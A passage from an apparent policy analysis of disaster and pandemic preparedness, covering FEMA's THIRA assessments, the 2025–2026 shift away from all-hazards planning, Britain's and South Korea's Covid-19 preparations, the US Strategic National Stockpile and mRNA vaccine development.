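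The river city from the start of this report shows how THIRA works. Its planners pick the threats that would strain the city most, such as a flood, a chemical leak and an epidemic, and estimate the effects of each. If the flood would put 12,000 people in shelters and the leak 3,000, the planners set a target of sheltering 12,000 people for two weeks. If they have room for only 7,000, they record a gap of 5,000 in a second document, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review, and say how they will close it. They base the target for decontamination on the leak.

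THIRA uses scenarios to decide how much general capacity to build. Planners use the flood to set the number of shelter beds, but the city can also use those beds after an earthquake that was not on the list. Local choice also addresses the complaint that one size does not fit all. Unlike in Davis's method, planners generally estimate only one version of each event, and the basic process does not require them to choose between shelter beds and decontamination units within a fixed budget.

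In *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, a RAND study for FEMA, Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues (2024) examined THIRA and a related assessment that communities carry out when planning to reduce damage from natural hazards. They reviewed documents and heard from 259 people. FEMA staff told them that many communities supplied sound data but that a significant proportion guessed or manipulated their figures. State and local officials frequently said that they used THIRA only to obtain grants, although a FEMA survey had suggested much wider use in planning and exercises. Both findings rely on self-reports, and officials may have been franker in an interview than in a survey run by the agency that pays the grants.

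The two assessments together took the average state in the sample more than 2,000 hours a year, or about the work of one full-time employee. Most states can afford that if the results are useful, but the burden is heavier for a Native American tribe. Five tribal officials told the researchers that they did both assessments alone. The researchers also found that the gaps states reported had little in common with those reported by their own high-risk cities, so a governor reading the state's review might not learn what the largest city lacked.

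Barnosky and colleagues also found that neither assessment was designed to anticipate events unlike those of the past. A community that plans for its worst flood on record will build enough shelters for that flood. The beds would still be useful in an unfamiliar emergency, but there might be far too few, and the community would have no target for any ability that only the new emergency required.

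### The order of 2025 and the strategy of 2026

On 18 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. It directed officials to review the main preparedness policies, including the 2011 directive, and recommend changes that would "move away from an all-hazards approach". Policies for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, were to shift to a "risk-informed approach". The order also gave states, local governments and individuals more of the responsibility for preparing.

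The order required a strategy within 90 days, but the White House published the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) a year late. The administration argues that the "existing all-hazards approach to risk has reached the limit of its utility". It calls that approach one-size-fits-all and suited to isolated emergencies, and says that modern disruptions spread from one system to another. Officials are to measure risk using "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

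Their main tool is meant to be a National Risk Register, which would quantify "natural and malign" risks to infrastructure and guide federal budgets and private investment. The order gave officials until mid-November 2025 to develop it. In June 2026 the White House still described the register as forthcoming, and no public version seems to have appeared since. An unpublished one could exist inside the government, because the order called for officials to publish the strategy but only to develop the register. That would be of little help to the states and companies whose spending the register is supposed to guide. The order's wording also omits accidents, such as one at a chemical plant, which are neither natural nor malign.

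### What "risk-informed" means

Neither document defines the term exactly. In practice it means estimating how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then spending where each dollar reduces harm the most. All-hazards planning already includes a risk analysis, so the two approaches are less opposed than the White House suggests. The strategy also calls for early warning, mutual aid, stockpiles and the ability to expand production quickly, all of which are general capacities.

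The case for the change is largely about cost. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, published as *Future of FEMA* (2025), the subcommittee's chairman said that natural disasters caused about $182.7 billion in damage in 2024 and that states were relying more on FEMA. The White House argues that federal money has rewarded states for neglecting disasters they could have foreseen. States would have more reason to prevent losses if they paid for more of them.

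Rising costs, however, are weak evidence against all-hazards planning, because costs also rise when storms become more severe or people build more houses near the coast. How the federal government and the states split the costs is also a separate question from how either should plan. The federal government could make states pay more for routine floods without changing all-hazards planning.

### Rare and unprecedented events

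Putting numbers on risk works best for common events. If a flood causing $50 million of damage strikes one year in ten, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and planners can check that figure against experience. A catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $10 million a year, so it ranks above the flood. But nobody can estimate such a small probability closely. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and if it is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only $1 million. Experts might reasonably disagree across that range, so the catastrophe could rank far above the flood or far below it.

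Officials who must estimate the probability of an event that has never happened have no record to work from, so they will either guess or leave the event out. Telling them to avoid speculative scenarios encourages them to leave it out. Officials following that instruction would probably still have accepted the Pam scenario, because hurricanes had threatened New Orleans before, but in 2000 they might well have rejected one in which two airliners destroyed the World Trade Center.

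The instruction addresses a reasonable concern, since planners can invent frightening scenarios without limit, and every dollar spent on an absurd one is unavailable for a likely flood. But the strategy also keeps a federal role in disasters that no state can manage alone, which tend to be rare. That makes the exclusion harder to apply, because the government is taking on extreme events while telling its analysts to be wary of imagining them. General capacity partly solves this problem. A risk register may miss a new kind of disaster, but any communications equipment it justified buying for hurricanes will still be available. However, planners may have to justify each purchase by its return against listed risks, which would make it hard to defend extra staff who mostly wait for the unexpected.

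### How emergency managers and other critics have replied

Much of the argument since 2025 has been about FEMA itself. A council Trump appointed to review the agency received more than 11,700 public comments. The Congressional Research Service reports that one outside group's analysis found them overwhelmingly in favour of maintaining FEMA's capacity and making good-faith reforms. The council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. It recommended reducing staff and moving some of them out of Washington, raising the amount of damage required before states receive help with rebuilding, and paying states a lump sum based on the hazard and the population affected. Several leading organisations of emergency managers had implored the council to preserve FEMA's workforce, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that recent cuts had made existing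 staff shortages worse.

These organisations were defending jobs in their own profession, but Katrina supports their point. FEMA was short of trained staff in 2005, and having the correct scenario and a national list of capabilities did not make up for the shortage. Moving the work to the states could succeed if the states hire people to do it. Otherwise, no one will be there to carry out either the all-hazards plans or the risk-informed ones.

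Other critics agree with the White House that all-hazards planning has faults but want different remedies. The disaster researchers Campbell and Louis-Charles call it too rigid for slow disasters such as drought and extreme heat, because federal disaster law requires an incident with a definite beginning and end. They would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and spend more public money on reducing damage before disasters happen. They too argue from cost, citing studies in which each dollar spent this way saves between $4 and $13.

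*How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* (Lucie, 2019) had made the opposite complaint, that the country had stopped preparing for attack. In 1993 FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, folded civil defence and wartime mobilisation into the all-hazards mission, which by then meant natural disasters. He broke up a directorate of 1,019 employees, and two years later FEMA had the equivalent of four and a half people preparing the country's resources for a national security emergency. Under the same all-hazards label, the Department of Homeland Security later listed 15 scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks.

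## Covid-19 in Britain and South Korea

After 2003, American planners treated an influenza pandemic as one of 15 scenarios. The British government put a pandemic at the top of its risk registers for the decade before Covid-19, and in 2019 many people thought Britain was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. South Korea had prepared for a repeat of its 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that killed 38 people there. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is about 30 per cent larger.

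### Britain's influenza strategy

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) was Britain's only national plan for a pandemic. Its planners worked to a *reasonable worst case*, a scenario chosen to be severe but still plausible. From the influenza outbreaks of the twentieth century, they assumed that up to half the population could fall ill, and that up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die if no treatment worked. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that means:

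67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The department thought this combination improbable, so it told local planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It also warned that the worst case was not a prediction. A single set of figures was useful because a hospital and a nearby mortuary could otherwise have planned for different epidemics.

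The department's second assumption, that nobody could stop a pandemic influenza virus, had more influence on what Britain built. The department held that trying to stop one would be "a waste of public health resources and capacity". People with influenza usually fall ill within two or three days of infection, which leaves little time to find their contacts. In models, cutting air travel to Britain by 90 per cent delayed the peak by only one or two weeks.

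Several policies followed from this assumption. Officials would test patients and trace their contacts only in the first phase, before the virus was spreading freely, mainly to learn how dangerous it was. Sick people would stay at home voluntarily. The government would keep the borders open, would not screen arriving passengers, and would normally let public events continue. It would rely on stocks of antiviral drugs until manufacturers could supply a vaccine, four to six months after scientists identified the virus.

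Most of this was defensible for influenza, but a government that expects to trace contacts for only a few weeks has no reason to pay for laboratories and staff that could do it for a year.

### The gap between two scenarios

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), its first, was published in July 2024 and concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's national risk assessments had contained two scenarios for new infectious diseases, and the report gives the number of deaths in each.

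| Risk assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003, and in 2019 they assumed that basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. Their two scenarios therefore covered a huge epidemic that nobody could stop and a tiny one that contact tracing could. Covid-19, with 225,668 recorded deaths in Britain by June 2023, fell between them. It would have killed many more people without lockdowns and vaccines, so its potential scale was not far outside what officials had imagined. The surprise was mainly the kind of disease, one that spread as widely as pandemic influenza but that tracing and isolation could slow.

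Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that planning for influenza was a smaller mistake than the "flawed doctrine" of preparing to deal with mass illness instead of preventing it. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018 and had reason to present it as something he inherited, but the documents support much of what he said. A coronavirus plan based on the same doctrine would not have included mass testing either. The two mistakes are hard to separate, though, because planners had adopted the doctrine with influenza in mind and had dropped it for SARS.

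Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, defended the use of few scenarios, saying that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through several pandemics. Experts also widely agreed that influenza was the greatest predictable risk. Other witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", meaning an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected this because two dangerous new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already appeared since 2002. That seems right, since planners did not have to predict Covid-19 itself, only to ask what would happen if something like SARS spread more easily.

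The risk assessments also repeatedly claimed that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans that health agencies had written for themselves. It was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

British officials had studied the South Korean MERS outbreak. Davies, then England's Chief Medical Officer, commissioned an exercise because of it (Davies, 2016). Thirty-two participants from the health service and government met in London for a day in February 2016. In the scenario, travellers brought MERS back from Saudi Arabia, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

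Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) lists 12 actions from the one-day exercise. They included a live database of contacts, a plan for taking samples outside hospitals, a way to scale up one type of blood test, and a briefing on how South Korea had handled its outbreak. Participants argued most about quarantine. They knew that South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people but doubted that Britain could legally hold anyone in a hotel, and they left the matter to a future "options plan".

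It is unclear how many of the 12 actions were completed. When asked, Public Health England's successor, UKHSA (2023), said it held only part of this information. No minister appears to have received the exercise report until December 2020. Completing every action would have given Britain useful designs but little capacity, because 650 contacts is a small number. At the same 13 contacts per case, 1,000 new cases a day would produce 13,000 contacts a day.

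Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was far larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic in its seventh week. The strategy would have ended contact tracing by then, so the exercise could not test Britain's ability to do it. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. They listed 22 lessons and called for, among other things, emergency legislation and more work on how social care could take extra patients.

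The government set up a board in 2017 to improve its readiness for influenza, and officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. From late 2018 they put much of the board's work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and by June 2020 they had completed only eight of the 22 lessons. The draft bill became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Some of the Brexit work also helped, because it had shown officials how medicines reached British hospitals and where supplies might run short.

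### What South Korea changed after MERS

In May 2015 a man returned to South Korea from the Gulf and visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed MERS. He started an outbreak of 186 cases, most of them caught in hospitals. The government refused for more than two weeks to name the affected hospitals, and the public was furious.

The National Assembly changed the infectious disease law that year. The changes let investigators obtain a patient's phone location and card payments during an outbreak, and required the government to publish the places patients had visited. In 2016 regulators introduced emergency approval for diagnostic tests, which let companies and private laboratories supply them before the normal review was finished. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) gained a more senior director, a permanent operations centre and more trained investigators.

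On 17 December 2019, about two dozen KCDC specialists worked through an exercise in which a Korean family caught an unknown pneumonia in China and spread it to colleagues and hospital staff. They chose a coronavirus for the exercise because they thought the country was already fairly well prepared for influenza. They developed a procedure for identifying the virus and testing for it. One of them later said the timing was luck.

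### The first months of 2020

| Date | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Officials start screening travellers from Wuhan | |
| 20 January | First confirmed case | |
| 27 January | Officials ask about 20 companies to develop a test | |
| 31 January | | First confirmed cases |
| 4 February | Regulators give the first test emergency approval | |
| 7 February | Hospitals and private laboratories begin testing | Public Health England starts sending its own test to regional laboratories |
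| 18 February | A member of a church in Daegu tests positive, revealing a large outbreak | |
| 23 February | The government declares its highest alert, and a Daegu hospital opens a drive-through test site | |
| 29 February | Daily cases reach 909, the peak of the first wave | |
| 2 March | The first residential centre for mild cases opens | |
| 12 March | | The government stops routine testing and tracing outside hospitals |
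| 22–23 March | The government urges churches, gyms and nightclubs to close for 15 days | The government orders people to stay at home |
| 26 March | Investigators begin using an automated system to combine phone and card records | |
| 1 April | All arrivals must quarantine for 14 days | |

Britain had a working test as early as South Korea did, but by mid-March it could run only a few thousand tests a day, mostly in public laboratories. By then South Korea had tested about 270,000 people, roughly six times as many as Britain.

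Hallett described the 2011 strategy as "virtually abandoned" on its first encounter with the pandemic. The lockdown did depart from the strategy, which never mentioned one. Until mid-March, however, much of what ministers did was consistent with it. They traced the first cases, stopped tracing when the virus was spreading widely, kept the borders open and let large sporting events go ahead. The shortage of tests would have forced them to restrict testing in March anyway, but that shortage was partly a result of the strategy.

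Britain had the legal authority it needed for a lockdown. Ministers imposed it in England under a 1984 public health law that was not specific to influenza. But they lacked any prior thinking about when to use such a power or what it would cost. The Treasury had no plan for paying people to stay at home, and George Osborne, Chancellor until 2016, said he knew of no Western finance ministry that had one.

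South Korea's preparations did not fit Covid-19 perfectly either. MERS had spread mainly in hospitals, usually from visibly ill people, whereas people without symptoms passed on Covid-19 in churches and offices. The Daegu outbreak soon exceeded anything investigators had dealt with in 2015. Some patients died at home waiting for a hospital bed, and officials had to improvise the residential centres.

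### How much the preparations explain

South Korea had also planned for a particular threat, and it succeeded partly because the next pandemic was caused by another coronavirus. Antiviral drugs that worked only against influenza were a central part of Britain's plan, and they might have saved many lives if the 2020 pandemic had been influenza. But most of what South Korea built after MERS could be used against other diseases. Its laws covered infectious diseases in general, companies could win emergency approval for any urgently needed test, and its investigators could have traced measles or Ebola.

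Geography and luck are other explanations for the gap in deaths. South Korea's only land border is closed, so almost everyone arrives by air or sea, where officials can test and quarantine them. But Britain is an island too, apart from the border in Ireland. Britain did have worse luck, because travellers from Spain, France and Italy brought in the virus more than 1,000 separate times that winter and spring, while more than half of South Korea's early cases were linked to one church. Officials obtained the church's membership list of over 200,000 names and worked through it.

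South Korea also had about five times as many hospital beds per person as Britain. Its people were somewhat younger and less likely to be obese, and Hallett found that poor health and overstretched services had left Britain more vulnerable. These differences probably affected how many patients died, but they are far too small to explain why Britain's death rate was about 60 times as high in 2020.

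The effect of recent experience is harder to separate from that of preparation, because MERS both prompted the reforms and taught the public to take a new coronavirus seriously. Canada also had experience of a coronavirus, SARS, which killed 44 people there in 2003. Officials at Exercise Alice suggested learning from the Canadian response, yet Covid-19 killed more than 15,000 Canadians in 2020. Experience of an outbreak 17 years earlier was evidently not enough to prevent so many deaths, although more recent experience might have been.

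South Koreans' trust in their government, to which some people attribute the result, had fallen sharply in 2015, when the government hid the names of hospitals. The government seems to have regained some of it by publishing information quickly, as the new law required. But this openness also led to abuse in May 2020, when reports about patients' movements followed an outbreak in Seoul nightclubs, some of them popular with gay men. Officials introduced anonymous testing so that people would come forward. Britons might not have accepted the use of card and phone records on this scale, and the British government did not ask them to before the pandemic.

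New Zealand is the best evidence that policy choice mattered. It had no recent outbreak of SARS or MERS to learn from, and its pandemic plan, like Britain's, was for influenza. But that plan included stages called "keep it out" and "stamp it out" before the stage of managing widespread illness, which shows that a country could plan for influenza without assuming that the spread of the virus could not be stopped. In March 2020 New Zealand closed its border and locked down, and by the end of the year it had recorded 25 deaths. Its remoteness and small population helped a great deal, so its record does not show that Britain could have done as well.

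The more infectious Omicron variant overwhelmed South Korea's contact tracing in early 2022, and by mid-2023 the country had recorded about 35,000 deaths from Covid-19. Even so, its death rate was about a fifth of Britain's, largely because most people were vaccinated before they were infected. South Korea's measures had delayed widespread infection by nearly two years, although Britain's planners had written that nobody could rely on local measures to "buy time".

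The contrast between the two countries is therefore good evidence that a country should prepare to contain a new disease, but weaker evidence about which diseases to plan for. Britain's mistake resembles the one its defence planners made before the Falklands War, when they relied on allies for early warning aircraft. In both cases, planners made an assumption that was reasonable for the main threat, and so left out something they would need against a different one.

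### The Inquiry's recommendations and the 2026 strategy

Hallett also criticised Britain's institutions. She found the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine", with too little leadership from ministers and too little disagreement among their advisers. A single department took the lead for each kind of emergency, and she thought this unsuitable for one that affected the whole country. Her ten recommendations included:

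- a ministerial committee in each of the four UK governments, chaired by its leader or deputy leader
- risk assessments that cover a range of scenarios and consider how to prevent each emergency
- a UK-wide strategy for emergencies, reassessed at least every three years
- a pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six
- better data systems, and more research projects designed in advance and kept ready to start
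- outside "red teams" to challenge official advice
- an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness

The recommendations on scenarios and exercises have the strongest support. With a wider range of scenarios, officials might have noticed the gap between SARS and influenza, and a public deadline would have made the findings of Exercise Alice harder to forget. The case for new committees is less certain. The Inquiry showed convincingly that the system was confusing, but a simpler one could still have adopted the 2011 strategy, which all four governments accepted. The proposed research would cost little compared with most preparations. In the decade before the pandemic, the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine such studies.

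The UK Government (2025) replied in January 2025, accepting that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. In March 2026 it replaced the influenza strategy with DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which starts from how diseases spread, such as through the air or by mosquitoes, and from the principle that no two pandemics are identical. Ministers have promised about £1 billion for health protection, including surveillance and the ability to offer tests to the whole population, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. They are also drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", according to Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

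This is closer to capability-based planning. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official during the pandemic, told the Inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now thought more about flexible capabilities. Planning around the route of transmission is a sensible middle course, since masks and ventilation can help against many airborne viruses. Officials will still need scenarios to decide how many tests a day are enough. They will also have to keep paying for capacity in quiet years, which Britain has already found difficult. In 2021 the government opened a very large testing laboratory in Leamington Spa and closed it less than two years later.

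Some of the new strategy came from Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025. It was the largest pandemic exercise in British history and involved every government department, according to *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, an article from HEFMA, an association of health service estates managers. The full report is due in winter 2026, according to *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), a notice from ADPH, the association of public health directors. That is about a year after the main exercise, whereas the Inquiry had asked for three months. It is still faster than Cygnus, whose report the government did not publish until October 2020.

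## The American medical stockpile and the Covid-19 vaccines

When Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the federal government had been storing drugs and medical equipment for two decades, and its scientists had spent years studying vaccines against other coronaviruses. The store, the Strategic National Stockpile, had almost no protective equipment left by early April. The research was more useful, because Moderna, and Pfizer with its partner BioNTech, built on it to make vaccines that American regulators authorised that December.

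### A stockpile for anthrax and smallpox

The government created the stockpile in 1999 because it feared biological and chemical attacks. *Stockpile Responses*, a history by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which now runs the stockpile, lists the original concerns as botulism, anthrax, smallpox, plague, viral haemorrhagic fevers and tularaemia. Officials wanted to be able to deliver supplies to any community within 12 hours of deciding to send them.

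In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters, Congress made the stockpile an all-hazards store by widening its purpose to cover a bioterrorist attack "or other public health emergency". Officials later used it that way in Hurricane Katrina, the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks.

The stockpile's purchases changed much less. From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, the government committed about $4.8 billion to stockpile products, excluding special Covid-19 funds. About three-quarters went to products for anthrax and smallpox, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Protective equipment received about $6 million, or 0.1 per cent.

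Officials gave the auditors several reasons for buying anthrax and smallpox products. Companies had already developed these, while many products for other threats were still in development. Stocks also expire, the anthrax vaccine after four years and a smallpox pill after seven, so the government has to keep replacing them. The makers have few other customers and might close their production lines if the government stopped buying. The government spent $1.7 billion on four products from a single manufacturer.

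The New York Times was more critical in 2021, finding that companies' interests had driven purchases and that roughly half of the annual budget had gone on anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The White House then promised an audit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*. Both explanations could be true, because a company that relies on one main customer has a strong reason to lobby it, and the government cannot easily let its only supplier fail.

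### The masks issued in 2009

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile issued 85 million N95 respirators, fitted masks that block most airborne particles. Congress had paid for protective equipment with emergency money. The manufacturers' trade group urged the government to restock at once, but the government never replaced most of the masks, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The manufacturers stood to profit, but they were right about the shortage. From 2015 to 2019, officials placed no order over $1 million for protective equipment.

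During the pandemic, federal officials set a goal of a 90-day supply of each item. Dividing the goal by 90 gives the daily use they expected, which we can use to estimate how long the December 2019 stock would have lasted.

| Item | Held in December 2019 | 90-day goal | How long the stock would have lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 300 million | 4 days |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 7 days |
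| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.5 billion | 8 hours |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 265 million | 1.6 days |
| Eye protection and face shields | 5.8 million | 18 million | 29 days |

The stockpile also had 19,000 ventilators, against a later goal of 168,000, and no swabs or other testing supplies.

Staff distributed what they had efficiently. They adapted an influenza plan that divided supplies among the states by population, and sent out about 90 per cent of the relevant stock in three shipments between 11 and 24 March. By 9 April, Fortune (2020) was reporting that the stockpile was nearly out of masks, gowns and face shields. Dividing supplies by population was quick and hard to dispute, but it gave states with few patients as much per person as states with many.

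The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. The auditors found that staff had followed their procedures well but had far too little to send. They partly blamed planning that concentrated on deliberate attacks and influenza. That focus explains the lack of testing supplies, because planners had expected doctors to recognise pandemic influenza by its symptoms. It does not explain the lack of masks, which hospitals would also have needed in an influenza pandemic, though planners had not expected them to need so many.

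Officials had some warning from a four-day pandemic influenza exercise in August 2019, which found that American factories could not make enough protective equipment and that other countries would keep theirs. The report on the exercise came out in January 2020, too late to act on. The expert group that advised on purchases had also stopped meeting from 2018 to 2020, so staff were still basing purchases on a review completed in 2016. More recent advice might not have helped, since the group had recommended against buying masks when money was short.

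### Whether to store what the market sells

The group reasoned that a stockpile should hold what the market will not supply. Greg Burel, the stockpile's former director, explained to Congress in June 2020 that many companies make masks and hospitals buy them every day, but no hospital buys smallpox vaccine. If the government didn't pay for the vaccine, there would be none, and nobody could produce enough in the days after an attack. The stockpile's budget was roughly half a billion dollars in most years, so money spent on masks was unavailable for products that only the government would buy.

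This is a good argument for keeping the specialised products, which can also be useful against threats other than the ones that justified them. In 2022, officials used smallpox vaccine from the stockpile against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease.

The argument is a weaker reason to hold few masks, because it assumes that products sold in normal times will be available in an emergency. That assumption holds for a hurricane, when undamaged regions can send supplies, but in 2020 hospitals around the world wanted masks at the same time. American hospitals kept little in reserve because they relied on frequent deliveries, many of them from abroad, and some bought masks from paint stores and beauty salons. A better test would have been whether manufacturers could increase production as fast as demand might grow.

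Masks would have been affordable. At a dollar each, 300 million N95 respirators would cost $300 million, a large part of one year's budget but a small part of ten years'. In the first two years of the pandemic, the government committed about $5.5 billion to protective equipment and ventilators for the stockpile. Storage and replacement add to the cost, and officials told the GAO that they had no legal power to sell masks before they expired. Officials could pay suppliers to hold extra stock and sell the oldest first, but they found that for cheap goods that keep well, this usually costs more than storage.

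The policy had changed little by July 2026, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The stockpile will still give priority to products without a commercial market while helping states build their own stocks, although separate reserves generally have to hold more in total than a shared one. The stockpile received $980 million in 2025, and the president requested $750 million for 2026. ASPR estimates that the stockpile will need more than $2 billion a year from 2027, but made that estimate without considering other demands on the budget.

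### How a vaccine platform works

Manufacturers make many older vaccines by growing a virus and then killing or weakening it. Working out how to do this for each virus often takes years. A *vaccine platform* is a method that stays nearly the same from one vaccine to the next, so developers change only the part that matches the new disease.

In an mRNA vaccine, that part is a strand of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Manufacturers make a strand that codes for one protein from the virus and enclose it in tiny particles of fat. After an injection, the patient's own cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers need only the virus's genetic sequence to begin, as *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains, and they don't need the chicken eggs in which manufacturers grow most influenza vaccine.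 For the next disease, they can reuse the particles, much of the equipment and what they learned from earlier trials.

The platform itself had taken years to develop. Human trials of an mRNA influenza vaccine carried in such particles began in 2015, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*.

### From sequence to authorisation in 2020

Moderna developed its vaccine with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Two reviews, *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines* and *SARS-CoV-2*, give the start dates of the vaccine's first and last trials.

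| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists publish the genetic sequence of the virus | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and NIH settle the vaccine's design | 3 |
| 16 March | The first trial begins, with 45 adults | 66 |
| 27 July | The final trial begins, with a target of 30,000 people | 199 |
| 18 December | American regulators authorise emergency use | 343 |

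Regulators had authorised the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine a week earlier, on 11 December. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* reports that the two vaccines reduced Covid-19 cases by about 95 and 94 per cent in their final trials.

The platform saved the most time at the beginning of development. Testing the vaccine in people took 277 of Moderna's 343 days, and a faster way to design vaccines would have shortened that very little. The trials went quickly because governments and companies spent heavily and because the disease was so common that researchers soon had enough cases to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants.

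China also approved a vaccine made from killed virus at the end of December 2020, so platforms were not the only way to produce a vaccine within a year. However, mRNA developers were the first to report results from final trials.

### The research on MERS

Moderna could finalize its vaccine design in three days because scientists already knew which protein to use and how to alter it. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) traces this knowledge to work on older viruses.

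Coronaviruses enter human cells with a surface protein called the spike, which changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. A vaccine should teach the immune system to recognise the earlier shape, because antibodies can then block the virus before it gets in. But spikes made in the laboratory tend to spring into the later shape. Before the pandemic, NIH researchers found that they could hold the spike in its earlier shape by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, a stiffer one. This worked for the viruses that cause MERS and SARS and for a third coronavirus, which causes colds. The researchers had also protected mice against MERS with an mRNA vaccine that encoded the altered spike.

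In January 2020 scientists made the same two changes to the spike of the new virus. Moderna, Pfizer with BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax used the altered spike, although the last two companies used different platforms. Researchers at Oxford used another platform, a harmless chimpanzee virus that carries the gene for the spike. They had already tested a MERS vaccine of this type in people, and the safety results let them start large trials sooner.

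A Covid-19 vaccine could work without the two proline changes. Oxford's vaccine used an unaltered spike, and Britain authorised it on 30 December 2020. It was less effective in trials than the two mRNA vaccines, but it differed from them in so many other ways that we can't say how much the unaltered spike mattered.

A vaccine platform is a general tool, but developers have to study particular viruses to learn what to put into it. Scientists published the genetic sequence of HIV in 1985, and 35 years later there was still no licensed vaccine, largely because nobody had found a protein design that produced reliable protection. If the Covid-19 virus had come from a family as poorly understood, Moderna could still have made some mRNA in January 2020, but probably not a vaccine that worked.

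### One virus from each family

Scientists cannot study every virus that might cause a pandemic, so they can choose a representative from each important family, called a *prototype pathogen*, and work out which protein a vaccine should target, how to stabilise it and what immune response protects people. If a relative of that virus then starts to spread, developers can adapt the design. They had already done this with Zika, drawing on earlier work on yellow fever, dengue and other viruses of the same family.

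This approach lies between threat-specific and general preparation. Planners need to guess only the next virus's family. They can still be unprepared if the virus comes from a family they left out or differs too much from the virus chosen to represent its family, and developers must check each new vaccine for side effects.

Private companies have little reason to do this work, because most prototype vaccines will never sell in large numbers, and one that stops an outbreak early also ends demand for it. Monrad and colleagues add that public funders who pay for one disease at a time undervalue the research, because much of the benefit may come from a vaccine against a different disease. They want funders to count that benefit and to back several platforms, because different viruses may require different kinds of immune response.

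The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations set up after the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, combined these ideas in a goal it announced in 2021. It wants the world to be able to get a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. On 19 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, Moderna's first trial had been running for five weeks.

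In the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that worked with Moderna, says scientists could skip the first trial of a new vaccine if they had already tested a prototype in people. He says they might then know within 100 days that the vaccine probably worked. He doubts that they could finish a trial of 30,000 people in that time, or that manufacturers could make enough doses for everyone. A 100-day vaccine would therefore require regulators to accept weaker evidence than they had in 2020, and someone to pay for factories before the emergency.

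Even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days, people would have to depend on masks, tests and drugs for more than three months. Kuiken and Gottron (2023), in *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a study for Congress, suggest that vaccine platforms could eventually reduce the need to store some vaccines, but that the stockpile should keep them until the technology is proven. A 100-day wait would be far too long for people who have inhaled anthrax spores, because they need antibiotics within days.

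### The cancelled mRNA projects and the position in 2026

In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines did not protect effectively against upper airway infections such as Covid-19 and influenza. He wanted to move the money to platforms he considered safer and that would keep working as viruses mutated.

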